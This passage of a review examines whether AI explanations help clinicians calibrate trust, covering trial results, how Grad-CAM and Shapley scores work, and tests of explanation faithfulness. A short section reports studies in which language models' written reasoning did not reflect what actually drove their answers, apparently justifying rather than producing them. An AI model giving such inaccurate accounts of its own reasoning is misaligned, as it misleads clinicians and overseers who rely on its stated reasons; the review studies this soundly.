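| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

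The model's estimates clearly helped. After the explanations appeared, trust if anything went down, and the only statistically significant change was a tiny rise in confidence. That rise may also reflect practice, since the clinicians were seeing the images for the third time.

Accuracy improved slightly on average, but the effect varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, two clinicians' average errors shrank by 7.1 days each, while four clinicians did worse, two of them by more than 4 days. The paper's statistical test treats the rounds as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician with themselves, using the individual changes listed in the paper, gives a 95% confidence interval for the average change from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanations may therefore have been fairly useful on average, or slightly harmful.

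Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. But with only ten clinicians, a correlation had to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

Clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve (the correlation between ratings and change in error was −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians knew when explanations were helping them.

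The explanations may have reduced some clinicians' errors simply by persuading them to copy the model more often. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians who followed it more closely would usually improve, and would probably call the explanations helpful. One of the two who improved most went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%. Another clinician, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their average error grew by 4.4 days. With a poor model, the same two reactions might have had the opposite results. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the other clinician who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model on only 37% of images.

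*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper on AI reasoning displays, argues that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice. In this experiment, the average weight hardly changed, but only because large individual shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

The confidence ratings are weak evidence of calibration. In the third round, clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling ratings and more 2s and 4s. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were using the explanations to judge when to be confident. The spread alone doesn't establish this, because the 4s would also have to fall on the more accurate estimates. DHInsights, a digital health site, reports an experiment in which physicians' confidence matched their correctness better with written explanations, but accuracy did not improve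 significantly.

### Higher trust in melanoma diagnoses

Trust did rise in a larger experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of skin. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with its diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well.

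The researchers designed the system to use dermatologists' terms. It checks the image for features from a standard list, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that point to it. The explanation names these features and outlines them on the image, whereas a heatmap shows only which areas influenced the diagnosis.

Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, but this further gain could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, explanations also increased clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% on average and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

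Those percentages overstate the changes. The paper's averages imply that, on the ten-point scale, trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (down 50%), that method gives an average rise of 25%, even though the mean rating is unchanged.

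The experiment also tested calibration directly, because the third round showed clinicians a confidence figure for each AI diagnosis, adjusted to reflect how often the model was right. Clinicians trusted uncertain and confident predictions almost equally, with average scores of 6.96 and 6.95. Their confidence in their own diagnoses differed by only 0.13 points between the two.

Clinicians didn't become more selective about following the AI either. They agreed with it in 77.1% of cases without explanations and 79.5% with them. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This second increase could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Each clinician judged only about 15 images, so each saw few AI errors. But calibration would require clinicians to agree less often with wrong advice, and there is no sign in the data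 that they did.

Trust depended far more on whether clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the AI gave the same reasons as the clinician, though the correlation was weak (0.23). The HIV staff Wu and colleagues interviewed likewise said that an AI would have to match their clinical reasoning before they trusted it.

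Clinicians who are usually right can reasonably judge the AI by whether it agrees with them. This fails when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, because the matching answers raise the clinician's trust in both. It also makes clinicians distrust the AI when it could correct them.

As in the pregnancy study, the explanations always came last, so familiarity may have raised confidence and trust. The third round introduced the AI's confidence figures along with the features and outlines, so the small rise in trust can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

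### Whether useful explanations change decisions

Clinicians may also say that an explanation was useful without acting on it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients with sepsis. The doctors had no advice for some patients, and for others they saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the patient features that had influenced it most.

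The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. Explanations made no difference to the shift in vasopressor doses. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

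Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. Ratings did track results in the pregnancy study, but Nicolson and colleagues were comparing them with accuracy. The sepsis patients had no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran and colleagues could compare ratings only with how closely doctors followed the AI. A doctor might reasonably rate an explanation as useful because it revealed a poor reason for the suggested dose, and then reject the advice.

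In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers tracked physicians' eye movements as they examined six simulated sepsis patients and received AI recommendations, some of them unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, physicians did not pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, which makes it unlikely that the explanations would lower their trust in bad advice.

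### What clinicians say their trust depends on

Surveys disagree about how much explanations contribute to trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. If so, a convincing display could lead clinicians to trust an unreliable system. But the gap can't show whether transparency or reliability matters more, because the first question was about what would increase trust and the second was about whether current systems are reliable and accurate.

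In *Towards HCXAI*, a Spanish survey, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez collected questionnaires from 41 health professionals and interviewed six. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust or distrust an AI. The researchers acknowledge that their sample came mostly from Navarra and that their email invitations may have attracted people already interested in AI. Health professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* also treated accuracy and reliability as the core conditions for trust.

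Survey respondents express a strong demand for explanations when asked about them directly. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, however, intensive care doctors changed their doses as much when a recommendation came without an explanation as when it came with one. The two studies involved different people making different kinds of decision, but the contrast is a reason for caution in predicting behaviour from such survey answers.

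More information can also reduce trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI displays with the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Average trust was 4.95 with the Centor score, 4.62 with an AI that showed the contribution of each symptom, and 4.65 with one that showed its performance figures. If the AI improved accuracy, as the title states, clinicians may have trusted the better tool less. But the Centor score is familiar, so the lower trust may reflect unfamiliarity with AI more than any effect of explanation.

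### Physicians and an AI agent's reasoning trace

Some newer AI systems act as agents that search the literature, run calculations and analyse images before answering, and they show these steps in a reasoning trace. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman with poorly controlled asthma and a very fast heartbeat. The agent first considers adenosine, the usual treatment, then checks whether it is safe for someone with asthma. It finds a guideline that advises against adenosine and recommends verapamil instead. A physician can look up the guideline, which makes this kind of explanation easier to check than a claim with no source.

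In a study by Yan and colleagues, three physicians evaluated reasoning traces and answers for 315 cases from medical exams and similar sources. The study compared an agent, OpenAI's o3 with tools, with the same model without tools and with GPT-4o, which gave answers without a reasoning trace. Newer models have since overtaken o3. The physicians judged the agent's trace the more trustworthy in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

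The agent answered correctly in only 110 of the 315 cases (34.9%), even though it could name up to five possibilities in each. Physicians preferred its trace in 265 cases, so they must have preferred it in at least 155 of the 205 cases it got wrong, or about three-quarters. They could also reject both traces, so they did not have to choose between two bad ones.

The researchers measured calibration by asking physicians to rank the three final answers. They counted ranking an answer first as trust and ranking it second or third as distrust.

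| | Agent with tools | Same model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% (49 of 205) | 27.4% (67 of 245) |
| Aversion: correct answers not ranked first | 4.6% (5 of 110) | 52.9% (37 of 70) |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the agent significantly reduced these errors of trust. Most of the difference comes from aversion, and the ranking probably produced much of that difference. When both versions gave the right answer, only one could take first place, and the other counted as a case of aversion even though the physician might have been happy to follow either. The agent took first place in 105 of the 110 cases it got right, so the version without tools would nearly always have counted as a case of aversion when both were correct.

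The ranking also distorts the measure of over-reliance, because physicians had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong and they would have used none of them. The difference between 23.9% and 27.4% could easily be due to chance. Physicians ranked the agent's correct answers first far more often than its wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But the study never showed the same answer both with and without its trace, so its results don't establish whether the trace helped.

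### Telling users about a model's limits

Developers could also try to calibrate trust by warning people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 418 members of the British public. Each participant judged 15 AI skin-lesion assessments, which included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

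Each participant had seen one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions. Others showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fullest introduction also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases they saw. The warning about limits significantly changed the calibration of case-by-case trust ratings on three of the six benchmarks, and only compared with the introduction that had no examples. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for people's prior attitudes. The abstract's statement that disclosing limits "reliably impacts" calibration is therefore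 stronger than the results support.

Calibration also did not improve as participants worked through the 15 cases. The set of cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in case-by-case calibration, and the introductions explained about another 3%. Part of the 31% comes from the method, because the AI's accuracy, and therefore the benchmark for calibration, differed between sets.

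The measure also tests only overall calibration, which people can achieve without noticing a single error. The participants were lay people with little basis for judging a skin lesion, so clinicians might make better use of the same warning.

### How often studies test calibration

Studies measure clinicians' level of trust much more often than its calibration. Ud Din and colleagues found that 33 of the 51 medical imaging studies they reviewed explicitly measured trust or confidence. Explanations increased it in 24, had mixed effects in seven, made no difference in one and lowered it in one. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two of these had good results, two had bad results, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

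The count of 24 probably overstates how reliably explanations raise trust. Twenty of the 51 studies collected ratings without a formal comparison, and the median study had ten clinicians. For example, *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a pilot study of maternal health in Bangladesh, reports 54.8% trust among 14 health professionals as evidence that explanations enhance trust. That figure alone does not show that trust increased or that it was deserved.

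The six tests of wrong advice are also weaker than they look. Two had bad results, but Bergomi and colleagues had no condition without explanations, and Rezaeian and colleagues showed every clinician the displays in the same order. The two studies with good results were small, and both used displays that made clinicians compare alternatives. One, with 16 participants, showed similar past cases, and the other, with 10, gave evidence for and against a diagnosis.

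A review of larger studies found less consistent effects on trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the ten that examined how explanations affected trust and related attitudes, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect.

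Calibration requires clinicians to trust the AI less when its advice is wrong. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, trust fell when the AI explained incorrect advice. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Counting every rise in trust as a success and every fall as a failure would misclassify the first two studies and might misclassify the other three.

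Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust" and measure clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. Only five of the 45 studies did so. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed them over time, although people normally learn how far to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong.

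## Whether explanations reflect what the model did, and how poor ones mislead

A clinician who distrusts advice because its explanation looks wrong is assuming that the explanation reflects what the model did. That assumption can be wrong, so an explanation can look strange even when the model is sound, or sensible when it is faulty.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it seems reasonable to a reader. Clinicians can judge plausibility by comparing the explanation with the patient and with what they know of medicine, but they can't judge faithfulness this way because it depends on what happened inside the model. The table gives an example of each combination for the patient with the cough, whom the AI has diagnosed with pneumonia.

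| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model responded to cloudy tissue in the right upper lung, and the heatmap marks that tissue | The model responded to a monitoring cable at the edge of the image, and the heatmap marks the cable |
| Unfaithful | The model responded to the cable, but the explanation points to cloudy tissue | The model responded to the cloudy tissue, but the heatmap marks the shoulder |

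A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous because the physician looks at the area it highlights, finds tissue that could well be infected and accepts the diagnosis, even though the model might have diagnosed pneumonia in anyone wearing that cable. An unfaithful and implausible explanation may instead lead the physician to reject a correct diagnosis. A faithful but implausible explanation is a useful warning, but clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gained little from heatmaps that marked bones instead of lungs.

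According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a heatmap may overlap a lesion, and so look right, without reflecting the evidence the model used. The overlap may instead come from the structure of the image or the way the software prepared it.

Researchers often test only whether explanations look plausible, and only for correct predictions, where plausibility matters least. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. The model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the score can't show whether heatmaps for wrong predictions would have looked less plausible.

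### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, the method behind most of the heatmaps in these experiments, starts from a late stage of the network's processing. By then, the network has turned the X-ray into a stack of coarse grids called channels, each of which is most active where the image contains some pattern that the network has learned. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, gives the formula, which amounts to this:

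1. For each cell of each channel, the software calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if that cell became slightly more active. This rate of change is the gradient.
2. It averages the gradients across each channel to get one weight for the whole channel.
3. At each position in the grid, it multiplies every channel's activity by that channel's weight and adds up the results.
4. It changes negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and adds colour.

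The addition in step 3 explains why a heatmap shows where but not what. Suppose one channel responds to cloudy texture and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to straight bright edges and has a weight of 2. A patch of cloudy lung with a texture activity of 8 gets 0.5 × 8 = 4. A cable with an edge activity of 2 gets 2 × 2 = 4. Both positions turn the same shade of red, and the physician can't tell which pattern produced it. (Real channels rarely have such tidy meanings.)

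Step 4 removes more information, because areas that counted against pneumonia look the same as areas that didn't matter. The smooth outline of the red patch also suggests more precision than the method has. In the network that Kayser and colleagues used, each of the 1,024 channels is only seven cells wide and seven high, so on an X-ray 35 cm across, one cell is 5 cm wide.

In many networks, the score for a diagnosis is a weighted sum of the channels, averaged over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map is then just the score spread out over the image. It can show which areas raised the score, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

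### How a Shapley score is calculated

SHAP and related methods divide a prediction among the patient's features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The software adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model gives the average patient a 30% chance of needing a hospital bed. Given only that a particular patient's C-reactive protein is high, it predicts 60%. Given only that the patient is young, it predicts 20%. Given both facts, it predicts 40%.

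| Order | Effect of C-reactive protein | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein first | 30% to 60%: +30 | 60% to 40%: −20 |
| Age first | 20% to 40%: +20 | 30% to 20%: −10 |
| Average (Shapley score) | +25 | −15 |

The scores add up to the prediction, since 30 + 25 − 15 = 40. But they don't show that a high C-reactive protein mattered less because the patient was young. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the method that also scores pairs of features, because the effect of one blood glucose reading on an insulin dose depends on the doses before it.

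The scores are usually estimates as well. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million different orders, so the software uses a sample of them. To treat a feature as unknown, it usually fills in values from other patients, and a different choice of patients can give different scores.

Even exact scores describe the model, not the disease. Brankovic and colleagues warn that SHAP shows associations between features and outcomes without establishing causes. A score of +25 for C-reactive protein doesn't mean that lowering the protein would keep the patient out of hospital.

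### Whether heatmaps depend on the model at all

The simplest test of faithfulness is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful saliency map should change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before.

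In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A physician who saw a crisp outline of a lung could easily think the model had analysed the lung.

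*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the images. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, any map has little else to mark. When the researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed the test.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it marks what mattered for a particular patient. Grad-CAM maps passed for both of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained, but were almost useless for finding the networks' mistakes.

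### Whether heatmaps mark the disease

Other tests compare heatmaps with areas outlined by radiologists. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding, using X-rays on which the model had detected the finding correctly. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its most intense point fell inside the outlined area 29.4% less often, on average, than a point chosen by radiologists. For lung lesions, the shortfall was 65.9%. The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists in overlap with the outlined areas was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or in several places.

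These comparisons measure plausibility, and a poor result has two possible causes. The model in the study was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but Grad-CAM's most intense point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM may have failed to show that the model used the device, or the model may have used something else and the map was faithful. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which.

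Newer results are mixed. On X-rays from the same Stanford collection, Chapagai and colleagues found that the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell in the right area for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with another, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, however, the figure was 91%. The three radiologists in that study were also more accurate with the heatmaps (99.9%, up from 96.7%), but they had already read every scan without them.

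Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a heatmap's position can help identify errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest instead of the rest of the image, then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct positive finding would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure with no predictive value would score 50%. The table gives the results for their convolutional network, the kind of model that Grad-CAM suits best.

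| Hospital | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from (US) | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford (US) | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi (Vietnam) | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The heatmap was not useful for flagging the model's errors at either US site, and in Hanoi it was less useful than the model's confidence. Combining the heatmap with confidence didn't help either. At the training hospital, after the researchers adjusted for confidence, the model was wrong slightly more often when its heatmap was more concentrated. In Hanoi, the model was right more often when the heatmap was concentrated, so a combined warning tuned at the training hospital performed worse in Hanoi.

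However, the measure is crude. Nearly all the network's maps concentrated on the chest to some degree, and the region the researchers counted as chest includes parts of the ribs and spine. The measure would miss a red patch over the wrong lung, which a radiologist could notice. The study shows that software can't rely on this feature of heatmaps to find errors, but an expert might still see more in them.

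### Testing faithfulness by hiding parts of the image

A more direct way to test faithfulness is to hide the areas a heatmap marks and see whether the model's output changes. da Silva did this with images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer and also measured how well each method agreed with pathologists' outlines. SHAP was the most faithful. Hiding the pixels it ranked highest lowered the model's probability of cancer by an average of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, so a hospital that chose a method by asking pathologists which maps looked right would pass over the slightly more faithful SHAP. Ordinary Grad-CAM came last on both measures.

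Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied a similar test to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Heatmaps for these models often show attention, which is how much weight the model gives each part of the image as it answers. The researchers greyed out one small square of an X-ray at a time and recorded how much the model's answer weakened. With three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, squares with more attention tended to matter slightly less (correlations of −0.05 to −0.17). On a second set of X-rays, the correlations were about 0.06. The maps therefore showed almost nothing about which areas drove the answer.

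Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with and without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so its answers hardly depended on the image and a heatmap over the image cannot explain them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these vision-language models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, which they report passed the same tests. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because one classifier's Grad-CAM maps peaked in the right area only 37.5% of the time, compared with 44% to 51% for the best method for MedGemma. The paper also gives no classifier results for covering the image square by square.

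### Whether a written rationale gives the real reason

Some text rationales are likely to sound right however the model reached its diagnosis, because of how they are generated. The model in Kayser and colleagues' system first chose a diagnosis, then wrote a rationale with that diagnosis as one of its inputs. It had learned from radiologists' reports what they write when they diagnose pneumonia, so it could produce a suitable sentence even if something other than the reasons it gave had led to the diagnosis.

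Large language models often write their reasoning before the answer, but that reasoning may not reflect how they reached it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a question influenced models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned those features. In a clinic, a referral note that says "probably pneumonia" might influence a model's answer even if its explanation mentions only the X-ray.

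In the one direct clinical test the review found, Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps from a model's reasoning and checked whether its prediction changed. Only about 10% of the steps made a difference on their own. This figure may understate how much the reasoning mattered, because steps can overlap. If a rationale cites a fever, a high C-reactive protein and a cloudy lung, and any two would be enough for the diagnosis, removing one changes nothing even though the model used all three. But overlap doesn't explain why removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. That result is more consistent with the model writing its reasoning to justify an answer than with using it to reach one.

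A correct answer doesn't mean the explanation is faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. The paper compares this with a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium and gets the mark without working through the case. If the pattern holds in practice, it is mildly encouraging for catching errors, because the stated reasons would be more informative when the answer is wrong.

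Researchers disagree about how to measure whether an explanation reflects what the model did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the sceptical side in its title, but it cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint that influenced the model. The rubric review found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal processing.

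An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if it cites a guideline the clinician can look up, but the clinician can't learn from it that the model relied on something the rationale leaves out.

### Insulin doses with shuffled explanations

He and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians bad explanations. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten features or pairs of features that influenced each dose most. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with its explanation too. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

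| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The researchers suggest that explanations may sometimes be necessary, because clinicians improved significantly on their unaided doses only when they saw the explanation. But their error did not differ significantly between seeing the AI's dose alone and seeing it with an explanation. The explanation also always came last, so the order could have affected the result.

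For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that the scores no longer belonged to the features beside them. For example, the effect of last night's blood glucose might appear next to the patient's age. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians.

The experiment with shuffled explanations suggests that clinicians read explanations and that nonsensical ones can hurt their performance. The evidence is thin, with eight clinicians and ten cases. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so a lower score may partly reflect clinicians sensibly becoming less confident when they saw a nonsensical explanation. Experts had checked the shuffled explanations to make sure that none described a plausible but rare situation, so the experiment tested explanations that were both unfaithful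 and implausible, which clinicians have some chance of recognising. It didn't test unfaithful explanations that seem plausible, which are more dangerous.

The system's ordinary explanations may be closer to that kind. The researchers found that some of the original explanations conflicted with medical knowledge, so they added rules to the score calculation. For example, one patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation counted this as a reason to give less insulin. With the new rules, it counted as a reason to give more.

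But the rules changed only the explanation, not the model that chose the dose. They corrected the original score if it was a calculation error, but if the model really had treated the combination as a reason to give less insulin, the rules hid a fault that a clinician would want to know about. Another rule reduced the weight that explanations gave to missing records, which could hide a model's reliance on gaps in the data.

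After these changes, the top ten items included 80.6% of the features that experts considered most important, up from 58.6%. The new explanations were therefore more plausible, but the researchers compared the old and new ones with medical knowledge and expert opinion, which can't show whether the new ones were more or less faithful to what the model did.

### Good and bad explanations of right and wrong advice

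Kayser and colleagues varied the quality of explanations separately from the quality of the advice. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7. Correctness is distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility, because an explanation can describe the X-ray correctly without reflecting what influenced the model. The researchers then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half. Their examples include collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), inhaled food or fluid (aspiration) and bleeding into the air sacs (alveolar haemorrhage).

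| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | "Convincing": correctly suggests pneumonia | "Misleading": wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage |
| Worse explanation | "Confusing": correctly suggests aspiration | "Revealing": wrongly suggests atelectasis |

The 85 doctors and medical students did best when good explanations came with correct advice and bad ones with wrong advice. In those cases, a heatmap and a text rationale together made them 6.3 percentage points more accurate than advice alone (elsewhere the paper gives 4.3 for what seems to be the same comparison). When explanation quality did not match advice quality, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

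Text explanations alone had neither effect. They made participants more likely to agree with the AI, largely regardless of how good the explanation was. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, this tendency made participants 6.6 points more accurate than they were with heatmaps. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was fairly accurate, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation.

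Participants who correctly rejected wrong advice found worse heatmaps more useful, but there was no such pattern with text. Bad heatmaps, unlike bad text, could therefore serve as a warning.

Some of these differences may come from the images, because the comparisons involve slightly different sets of X-rays. The researchers sorted cases by the rating of the particular explanation shown, but for advice alone they had to use the average rating across all three kinds of display. Some results lost significance after a correction for the number of tests, though the benefit of combining text and heatmaps remained significant.

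The "misleading" cases show that more faithful explanations wouldn't prevent every problem. If a model mistakes the opacity of an old tuberculosis scar for pneumonia, a rationale that points to the opacity can be both true and faithful to what the model did, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

### Faults in the design of displays

The clearest evidence that explanations can mislead involves fluent text about ambiguous signs, such as a cloudy area that could be pneumonia or blood. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. They also liked text best, so user complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced the problem, perhaps because readers could check the sentence against a place on the image.

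Heatmaps have the opposite fault, since they mark an area without identifying what is there. Participants ranked them last, slightly below having no explanation. A designer could name the finding beside the mark, as the melanoma system in Chanda and colleagues' study did, but the name helps only if it reflects what the model detected. If separate software adds a likely label to the red area, the display looks more plausible but is no more faithful to what the model did.

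Too much detail is another fault, although what the detail adds matters more than the amount. The most detailed display in Rezaeian and colleagues' study slowed clinicians without making them more accurate, and GPT-4's long differential lists did badly in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. By contrast, adding a heatmap to text in Kayser and colleagues' study barely increased the time per case (from 42.8 to 43.1 seconds) and made participants more accurate when the advice was wrong.

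Brankovic and colleagues recommend that dashboards show only highly relevant items that clinicians can act on. They give length of hospital stay as an example of an item to leave out or offer only as optional context. A long stay is associated with a higher risk of deterioration, but clinicians cannot change how long a patient has already been there. Leaving it out makes the list shorter and more useful for planning care. But if the warning rests mainly on length of stay, the omission also makes the explanation less faithful, and the clinician will look for a cause among the blood tests and vital signs still on the screen.

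## Whether clinical expertise protects against misleading explanations

In the study by Kayser and colleagues, fluent text about ambiguous signs swayed doctors and medical students towards the AI's answer. Specialists who have seen thousands of such signs might be harder to persuade. If so, the poor results from students and lay people would matter less for hospitals, which could show experts explanations with little worry.

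### Four displays for lay people and physicians

The largest test of whether clinical expertise protects against misleading explanations is the experiment behind MIT's article on user expertise. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed skin photographs to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study under another title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

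The lay people took a short lesson on melanoma and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of them correctly. The physicians and students had the much harder task of typing the three diagnoses they thought most likely for each of 12 photographs, with no patient history. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others saw the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images that had the same label, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and asked it for reasons. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which left it little room to express doubt.

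The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after participants saw the advice. It covers only participants who first judged each photograph without advice, because the others had no unaided result to compare with.

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
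| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

For lay people, text explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but text significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. Given these estimates, text would lower lay people's overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

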